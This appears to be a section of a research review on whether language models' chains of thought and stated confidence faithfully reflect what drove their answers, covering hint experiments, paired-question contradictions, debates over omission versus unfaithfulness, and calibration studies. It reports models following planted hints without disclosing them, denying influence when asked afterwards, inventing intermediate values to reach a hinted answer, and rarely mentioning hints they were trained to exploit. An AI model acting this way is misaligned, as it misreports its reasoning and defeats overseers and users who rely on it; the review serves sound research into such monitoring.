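Even when an answer depends on the written steps, a suggestion in the prompt can push those steps towards one answer without being mentioned in them. A list of important words should include such a suggestion, since its purpose is to identify the parts of the prompt that mattered. In tests with planted hints, chains of thought have mentioned the hint anywhere from almost never to about 90% of the time, depending on the model, the hint and how the researchers defined a mention. Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful.

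### The first demonstrations

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is an early and influential demonstration that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In one version, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks and that the chains of thought never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

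*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added six types of hint to exam questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises two further results from that study. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

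Other training for reasoning may make models more likely to mention what influenced their answers. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, mentioned them 7% of the time.

### Rates by model and type of hint

Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought in each case acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. For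 example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The type of hint mattered as much as the model. The table also includes figures from Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), on how often a simple keyword search found a reference to the hint.

| What the hint said | Cases where the answer changed | Keyword search found a reference | Judge found that the chain relied on it |
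|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 87.7% | 79.4% |

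The models' reasoning mentioned hints most often when they involved breaking rules and least often when they involved social pressure. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who reads chains of thought to catch misconduct, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model is just agreeing with them.

For the professor hint, the result depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Nearly every chain referred to the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A chain could note the opinion and then argue for the same answer on apparently independent grounds. A reader would see the hint but might not realise that the answer would have been different without it.

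The choice of classifier can change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12, at 98.9%, under a method that combined the keyword search with a panel of three other models, but seventh, at 68.3%, under the Sonnet judge. Young therefore argues that researchers can't compare rates from studies that use different classifiers. For example, Young's judge gave DeepSeek-R1 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed to the difference.

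Most hint tests also use misleading hints, which may overstate how often models acknowledge what influenced them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A model may be more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with its own working than one that agrees with it.

Readers who see only the final reply are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. Young's keyword searches found references to it in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a reply is usually a short summary, so the models may have left out the hint along with most of their other reasoning.

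### Asking the model afterwards

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, January 2026) reports a much lower rate. In December 2025, Mehta gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, exam questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. When asked simply to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

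These figures count every trial, including those where the hint had no effect. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for and ignored a tag that marked a wrong option as verified. The trial counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint, even though the hint did not influence the answer. The 20.7% is therefore not comparable with the rates from Chen and colleagues or Young, which cover only cases where the answer changed.

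After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of the ordinary trials, the model said it had noticed the hint, which Mehta interprets as evidence of deliberate omission. But this reply is weak evidence that the hint influenced the original answer, because the model can reread the prompt before it replies. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have inflated the rate.

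Mehta's breakdown of outcomes is also hard to reconcile with that figure. Mehta reports that models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 trials, then admitted it afterwards in 65 of these and denied it in 317. Yet models failed to confirm noticing a hint in only about 33 follow-up replies in the relevant conditions. The follow-up asked about both noticing the hint and being influenced by it, so the 33 may refer to the first question and the 317 to the second. If so, the models usually said they had seen the hints but denied having followed them.

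Mehta also told the models to look for hints and report them. Acknowledgement rose to 100%, but models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Both numbers are doubtful because the program that detected acknowledgements searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it would have counted a reply saying that the question contained no hints. In a separate comparison, models given the same instruction were less accurate (27.7%, down from 43.6%) and chose the hinted answer more often (53.2%, up from 29.5%). These measures don't depend on the word search, and they suggest that asking models to disclose what influenced them can change how much a hint affects their answers.

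### Hints that arrive through a tool

A model working as an agent reads emails, documents and search results as well as the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether the model's reasoning is equally likely to mention influences from each of these sources. The study covers 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

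In one scenario, the model gets a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. This information is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer them. It appears in either the user's message or a tool's output. A chain of thought passes only if the model states in it that it intends to tailor the answer to the user's political preference. Mentioning the user's politics isn't enough.

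All 15 models stated this intention less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main reason, because when 11 of the models saw the material on its own, each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

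Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case there was no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. Coincidences could still lower the overall acknowledgement rates, but they don't readily explain why the model acknowledged the same text less often when it came from a tool.

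Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between message and tool, and Mehta also found no significant effect from such a warning. Instructing models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, but for the Qwen 3.5 models this was mostly because their reasoning became less open about the user's message.

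There is less public evidence about the strongest closed models, whose full reasoning outsiders often can't read. Anthropic says that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects its later behaviour well. That claim is broader than the claim that the reasoning mentions what influenced an answer, and it comes from the model's developer.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model's reasoning might mention ordinary influences more or less often than it mentions hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unexplained influences on answers to plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, each made up of a question and its reverse, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other.

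One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs for the first question and 126 of 200 for the second. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that consistently applied either one would not have produced this pattern.

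Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that type.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The highest rate was 13.49% of pairs, for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two such pairs, or 0.04%, when it could reason for up to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its rate was slightly higher because it sometimes invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

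Claude 3.7 Sonnet can do well here and still omit about three quarters of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test because the two percentages have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all pairs of questions, most of which probably involved no strong bias. Chen and colleagues counted omissions only among answers that a hint had already changed. A model that is seldom biased can therefore do well on the first measure even if it rarely discloses the biases it has.

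The contradictions may also arise because changing a question's wording changes which facts the model recalls. In that case, the chain would be an accurate account of the reasons for each answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this does not fully explain the contradictions, because the models sometimes changed the facts, such as a film's release date, in ways that kept the answer the same. They could also partly predict a model's lean toward one answer from its internal activity before any reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

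### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations, which misrepresent how the model reached its answer, with incomplete ones, which leave something out. A model's computation runs through many components at once, and a chain of thought has to compress it into a sequence of sentences. On their view, some omissions are therefore inevitable, and the reasons in the text may still have contributed to the answer even if the hint isn't mentioned.

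Barez and colleagues start from the same mismatch between parallel computation and sequential text, but conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They consider a chain of thought unfaithful if it omits any critical cause of the answer, such as a decisive hint. They also worry about how often researchers rely on the written reasoning being an accurate account of the computation. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought do so, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

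Part of this disagreement is about the word "faithful", but some cases are clearly worse than omissions. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem along with a hint that the answer was 4. Its chain included a made-up intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint, so the chain falsely presented the calculation as the source of the answer. That can't be excused as incompleteness, and neither can changing a film's release date to suit the answer.

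Other chains are incomplete. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by experiment without relying on planted hints, describes chains that include no incorrect cause but still give a reader no way to predict what the model will do.

#### Sampling more chains

Zaman and Srivastava ran several experiments to support their view, mainly on three small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The usual hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains as unfaithful. They then applied two of the tests described earlier to those chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. Erasing individual steps from the model's parameters changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases for Llama 3.2 3B. Many of the flagged chains therefore contained material that affected the answer,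 though most still failed the dots test.

Their new measure, faithful@k, asks how likely it is that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The result is averaged over questions. If 20 chains led to the hinted answer and two of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10, faithful@5 is 0.45 and faithful@10 is 0.76.

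Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in data tags or was a pattern of black squares marking the answers, sampling more chains made little difference for any of the three models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since the model can mention the professor given enough attempts.

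Faithful@k can't establish this conclusion, because it rises with k whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. If a model mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its chains, faithful@k would reach about 0.89 at k = 16. At 0.1%, it would reach only 0.02, so a difference in base rates could also produce the contrast between the types of hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that tight token limits cause many omissions, but they sampled more chains rather than longer ones. A high score at k = 16 also doesn't help a user who reads a single chain, which may not mention the hint.

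The figures also depend on a weak judge, the model that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint. Compared with manual labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (precision), and it found only 31% of the real ones (recall). With 16 attempts, even occasional false reports add up. If the judge wrongly reported a mention in 5% of chains, faithful@16 would be about 0.56 for a model that never mentioned the hint. The nearly flat results for the other hints suggest that false reports were not that common everywhere, but the 0.9 figure needs checking with a better judge. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and erasure tests using only chains without any of the hint's words, and those findings held.

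#### Does the hint work through the chain?

Their mediation analysis gives better support to their case. It separates the hint's effect on the answer into a direct part and a part that passes through the chain of thought. The model first writes one chain without the hint and another with it. The researchers then mix the questions and chains and record p, the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)

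indirect effect = p(question without hint, hinted chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted chain. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If substituting only the hinted chain raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on two of the sets, and smaller for Gemma 3 4B on two. The direct effect was usually larger with data tags, while the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. The results were less uniform in Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, and with data tags its chains made the hinted answer less likely.

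In these results, the hint seems to slant the argument, and the slanted argument then helps to change the answer. This is evidence that the chain is not just decoration added after the hint has settled the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found much the same in two distilled models. The written reasons had some influence, as Zaman and Srivastava say, but a reader would still not learn from them what slanted the argument and changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of reporting and object only to calling it a measure of faithfulness.

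Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable amount is dangerous. That seems right where a hidden influence could do harm, as in a medical or legal decision. Unfaithfulness matters less to someone who only wants to check whether an argument holds up.

### The case that critics overstate the problem

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an internet forum essay from October 2024 or earlier, objects more broadly that researchers don't know how a model reached its answer, so they test whether the answer depends on the chain alone, which is easier. As noted earlier, an accurate chain can fail that test and a misleading one can pass it. The essay also argues that there is no reason to hold models to a higher standard than people, who don't list every factor behind their decisions either.

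The essay is most persuasive about tests that corrupt the chain. It compares them to a machine that takes over someone's voice, makes them say that people in France speak Italian, and then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. Saying "French" would be honest, even though it would contradict the earlier words. The objection is weaker for tests with planted hints, because nobody has altered the model's reasoning. No explanation can include every influence, but in these tests the omitted influence is the one that changed the answer. The essay's author later added a note saying that its account of Turpin and colleagues' study was mistaken but that the overall conclusions still held.

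Barez and colleagues reject the comparison with people because investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while many users of chains of thought don't check them. Training can also teach a model to leave its objectives out of its written reasoning. The essay partly supports this view, predicting unfaithful reasoning wherever training discourages a model from revealing its real reasons.

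The essay also compares chains of thought with other methods for interpreting models, which produce partial and error-prone descriptions of internal activity that take a lot of work to read. A chain of thought is in ordinary language, takes no extra work to obtain, and carries information that the model uses. The essay argues that if researchers had invented a tool with those properties, they would not discard it just because it sometimes left things out.

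### Would a word list reveal the hint?

None of the hint studies described here asked a model to rank or score the words of the prompt after it had followed a hint, so there is only indirect evidence about whether those rankings or scores would reveal what a chain of thought omits.

Having a model score every word has one advantage over a chain of thought. The model has to give some score to "Stanford professor", and a score of zero would be a definite claim that the words had no effect. An experimenter could disprove that claim by deleting the words and seeing the answer change. If a chain of thought leaves out the professor, its defenders can say it is merely incomplete. The advantage disappears if the model lists only its top few words, or if the cue is a pattern in the order of the options.

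But a model may not report the hint even when it has a place to do so. The word lists studied so far often resemble what a person would pick without any knowledge of the model, and a person explaining an exam answer would probably choose words from the question itself. Mehta's follow-up question is the closest to a direct test, since it also asks about influences after the answer. On one reading of the results, models that had followed a hint without mentioning it denied doing so in 317 of 382 cases, even though the question specifically mentioned hints and was therefore more direct than a request for important words.

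A list could also include the professor when the hint had no influence, just because the words stand out. A fair test would need both cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where the model saw the hint and ignored it, as in Siegel and colleagues' insertion tests. If the hint's words scored higher when the hint changed the answer, the list would be tracking their influence. The experimenter would also have to collect the list and the chain of thought in separate runs, because a model that had just written an argument without mentioning the professor might leave the professor off its list to match.

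## What does the model's stated confidence in its explanation show?

Users can also ask a model how confident it is in its explanation. In models from 2023, this stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, so it did little to help readers decide which explanations to trust. Newer reasoning models do somewhat better, and training can improve their confidence estimates a lot. But almost all of this research compares confidence with whether the answer is right, not whether the explanation is faithful.

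### Three claims behind one percentage

A figure such as 80% can refer to any of three claims.

| Confidence in | Example from the peaches problem | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Steven has 28 peaches | Look up the correct answer |
| A step | 17 + 11 = 28 | Check the arithmetic |
| The explanation's faithfulness | The model got 28 by adding 17 and 11 | Change the question or the steps and run the model again |

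A model can have good reason to be confident in one of its claims but not in another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, as described earlier, it would have been right to be highly confident in its answer and in the arithmetic in its explanation, but not in its claim that it had used that arithmetic to get the answer.

### Almost always near 100%

Tanneru and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to measure how confident models are in their explanations. They drew 100 questions from each of five datasets: three sets of math word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv), StrategyQA, and a set of sentences about sport that the model had to judge plausible or implausible. They tested GPT-3.5 and the older InstructGPT, and used GPT-4 in a smaller comparison.

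Stated confidence averaged 94.46% across both formats and all five datasets. It was slightly lower for commonsense questions than for mathematics, but still close to 100% with little variation. Tanneru and colleagues point out that if every explanation comes with the same confidence, users can't tell which ones to trust. Tanneru and colleagues also call the models overconfident, but the average alone doesn't establish this, because 94% would be the right confidence for a model whose reasoning was correct 94% of the time.

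The average also combines confidence in two different claims. The importance scores are supposed to reflect how much each word mattered for the answer, so confidence in them is confidence in faithfulness. But a model could justifiably be 100% certain that 17 + 11 = 28 without having used that step, so confidence in the reasoning doesn't imply confidence that it is faithful. The wording changes again in the appendix, where the step-by-step prompts for individual datasets contain a question about how certain the model is of its answer.

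### Measuring agreement instead

Consistency-based confidence doesn't rely on the model's own estimate. It measures how similar the model's explanations are when it explains the same answer several times. Tanneru and colleagues obtained the extra explanations in two ways:

- InstructGPT wrote 10 paraphrases of each question, such as "How many peaches does Steven possess?", and the model answered each one.
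- The model answered the original question five times at temperature 1.

They scored each new explanation for its agreement with the original and averaged the scores. For word lists, the score uses the top three words:

agreement = (number of words with the same rank in both lists) / 3

Suppose the original list is "17", "11", "fewer", and the model produces three more lists.

| New list | Words with the same rank | Agreement |
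|---|---|---|
| "17", "11", "fewer" | 3 | 1 |
| "11", "17", "fewer" | 1 | ⅓ |
| "fewer", "17", "11" | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.44, although all the lists contain the same words. A model that always chose these three words but ranked them at random would average ⅓. InstructGPT's averages for the five datasets were between about 0 and 0.4, so arbitrary ranking could explain part of the disagreement. Paraphrasing can also lower the score artificially. In one GSM8K question, some paraphrases replaced "collect" with "gather" or "acquire", and a list that used the new word would no longer match the original.

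For chains of thought, the score counts matching steps:

agreement = (steps in A with a match in B + steps in B with a match in A) / (steps in A + steps in B)

Two steps match if they entail each other, meaning each must be true if the other is. A separate language model trained to recognise entailment judges whether they do.

Let A be the three-step peaches chain from earlier. Suppose a second chain has two steps: Jake has 17 peaches, so Steven has 17 + 11 = 28. Two steps in A and both steps in the second chain have a match, so agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose a third chain has the same first step, but its second step is that Steven has 17 − 11 = 6. Now only one step in A and one in the third chain have a match, so agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. That score comes entirely from repeating a fact in the question, as the third chain's calculation is wrong. The average of the two scores is 0.6.

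Confusingly, the paper's formulas call this average "uncertainty", although it rises as the explanations agree more. Its plots call the same quantity explanation confidence.

### Are consistent explanations more faithful?

Tanneru and colleagues conclude that more consistent explanations tend to be more faithful, and suggest using consistency to test faithfulness. Their evidence is two plots for InstructGPT, one for word lists and one for chains of thought, each with one point per dataset. They report a positive correlation for word lists, and for chains of thought on four of the five datasets.

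With only five points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Dataset averages also can't show whether the more consistent of two explanations in the same dataset is more faithful, which is what a user would need to know.

For word lists, part of the correlation comes from how faithfulness and consistency are measured. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the listed words in the question with synonyms and checked whether the synonyms appeared at the same ranks in the new list. To measure consistency, they paraphrased the question or sampled again and checked whether the words kept their ranks. Both measure rank agreement, and both can involve small wording changes. A model that listed the first three nouns in every question would tend to do well on both, even if its answers didn't depend on those nouns.

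For chains of thought, the truncation test measured faithfulness, so the overlap is smaller. The type of question could still affect both measures. For example, chains for arithmetic problems might agree because they contain the same sums, and the answers might also depend more on the written steps.

A model can also give the same unfaithful explanation every time. If a professor's opinion changes the answer and every chain omits it, the chains may still agree closely. Faithful explanations can differ too, because a model sampled at temperature 1 might solve a problem in several ways and describe each one accurately.

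A table in the preprint by Tanneru and colleagues reports tests of a further claim, that correct answers come with more consistent chains of thought than wrong ones. It covers two models on five datasets, using both ways of obtaining extra explanations, for 10 tests per model. The published version reprints the table unchanged. For GPT-3.5, the difference was significant in none of the tests, and in three of them the wrong answers had slightly more consistent chains. For InstructGPT, it was significant in four tests, all in mathematics, and three of these would remain significant after a standard correction for running 10 tests.

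The table therefore gives some support to the claim for InstructGPT on mathematics, but not for GPT-3.5. Some real differences may have gone undetected because there were only 100 questions per dataset. The paper also says that the trend held for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K when the researchers used paraphrases, but its table gives a p-value of 0.92 for that comparison, so there is no sign of a difference.

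Tanneru and colleagues plotted consistency against faithfulness but didn't plot stated confidence, so their results don't show that consistency is the better guide to faithfulness. Stated confidence hardly varies, though, so it can't be a good guide.

### What calibration measures

Later research mostly asks whether models' confidence in their answers is calibrated. A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

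ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly.

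| Stated confidence | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% for right answers, 85% for wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. The third separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though it has the worst calibration error. For this reason, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns against using ECE on its own.

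### Does reasoning make confidence more accurate?

Reasoning before answering seems to help, at least compared with answering directly. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open-weight reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Their tables give identical results for two different reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every measure. One set is probably a copying error, which would make up to six of the comparisons unreliable.)

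On general-knowledge questions, the distilled reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about as accurate as its chat counterpart (73% and 72%) but better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.042 compared with the chat model's 0.129. The chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two of ten confidence bands.

To find out why, Yoon and colleagues removed different parts of the distilled model's chains and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. These are the results for the general-knowledge questions.

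| Chain of thought | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternative answers and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the other possible answers the model had written in its chain of thought raised the calibration error about as much as removing the whole chain, while accuracy stayed about the same. Removing the model's discussion of its own confidence made much less difference. The model's confidence therefore seems to depend mainly on whether it wrote down other possible answers.

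Podolak and Verma (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Read Your Own Mind*, using the same distilled model on 270 questions. Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. On factual questions, it improved even though accuracy didn't. A second model that read only the chain of thought could reconstruct very similar confidence levels.

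Podolak and Verma infer that the model has no hidden sense of its own certainty, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives in its written reasoning. If so, the figure reflects the text more than the computation behind it. However, the second model's success shows only that the chain contains enough information to estimate confidence, not that the first model used nothing else. The result may also depend on the choice of model. Forcing this distilled model to answer immediately seems to stop it from using knowledge it has, and might disrupt its confidence in the same way.

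### Does longer reasoning inflate confidence?

More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration further. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. These models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall.

Mei and colleagues then varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, meaning that the models became more confident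 in wrong answers.

These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who mainly compared reasoning models with chat models. When they made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of the chain, calibration did not reliably improve. Extra reasoning seems to help when it leads the model to the right answer or a serious alternative, but otherwise it may just add arguments for the answer the model already had.

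*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a larger effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its task was to match the confidence that human experts assign to scientific statements. On statements about climate change, the model was overconfident by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. This shows that reasoning can distort a model's judgment of how certain a claim is, but the task doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

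Weak evidence also comes from Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), who argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that calibration first improves and then worsens as reasoning gets longer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They acknowledge that this steady fall doesn't fit the predicted curve. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

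Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model, told it to look for flaws, and asked how confident it was in the original answer. This improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the hardest questions but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Confidence in individual steps

If a model stated its confidence in each step, readers could see where a chain of thought might be weak. Mei and colleagues tried a prompt that asks for this, similar to the one Tanneru and colleagues used. It did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration over a prompt that asked only for an answer and a confidence level. But they could check only the answers, so their results don't show whether low-confidence steps were more often false.

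*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measured confidence at each step from token probabilities, not from the model's stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, the calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Zhao had no record of which steps were correct, so each step's confidence was compared with the correctness of the final answer. The rise therefore does not show that the model's confidence was a less accurate guide to whether the later steps themselves were correct.

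The confidence also stayed near 0.81 throughout. At that confidence, we would expect an error of about 0.186 when 63% of answers are right, as they were here. The error would be 0.312 if only about half the chains with an eighth step led to the right answer. The rise in error may therefore just reflect that harder problems need longer chains.

Zhao had more success with a consistency-based method, which samples five ways of finishing the chain from each step and measures how much the answers vary. When the variation never increased from one step to the next, 68.8% of final answers were right, compared with 46.8% otherwise. The model's judgments of its own solutions barely correlated with correctness (0.02).

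The hedges in a chain of thought can also give some indication of whether individual steps are true. In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu (2026) asked distilled DeepSeek models to write biographies. A language model labelled the factual sentences in their reasoning as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, and Xu checked the facts against Wikipedia. The expressed certainty matched the truth to some degree, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. These results are preliminary, come from a single task, and don't show whether the models used the sentences they wrote.

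### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence during reinforcement learning. One common reward is:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has probability q of being right, its average reward is 2qc − c², which is highest when c equals q. For example, if the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%.

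In practice, a model can learn only from the confidence figures it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open-weight models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. A model that almost never writes 40% rarely learns that 40% would have received a higher reward.

Wang and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage of training on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and either 100%, if the answer was right, or 0%, if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which they trained only on mathematics.

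| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Varied examples first, then the same reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Rewarding only right answers did little to make the model's stated confidence more accurate. The full method greatly reduced the calibration error, but on subjects outside the training data, the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

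Finlay and colleagues argue that what a model's stated confidence should estimate depends on when the model states it. Before the model reasons, its confidence can only estimate how often it would solve the question, so they train this figure on the success rate over many attempts. After the model answers, its confidence should estimate whether that particular answer is right. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to give both figures cut calibration error on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best single-figure method.

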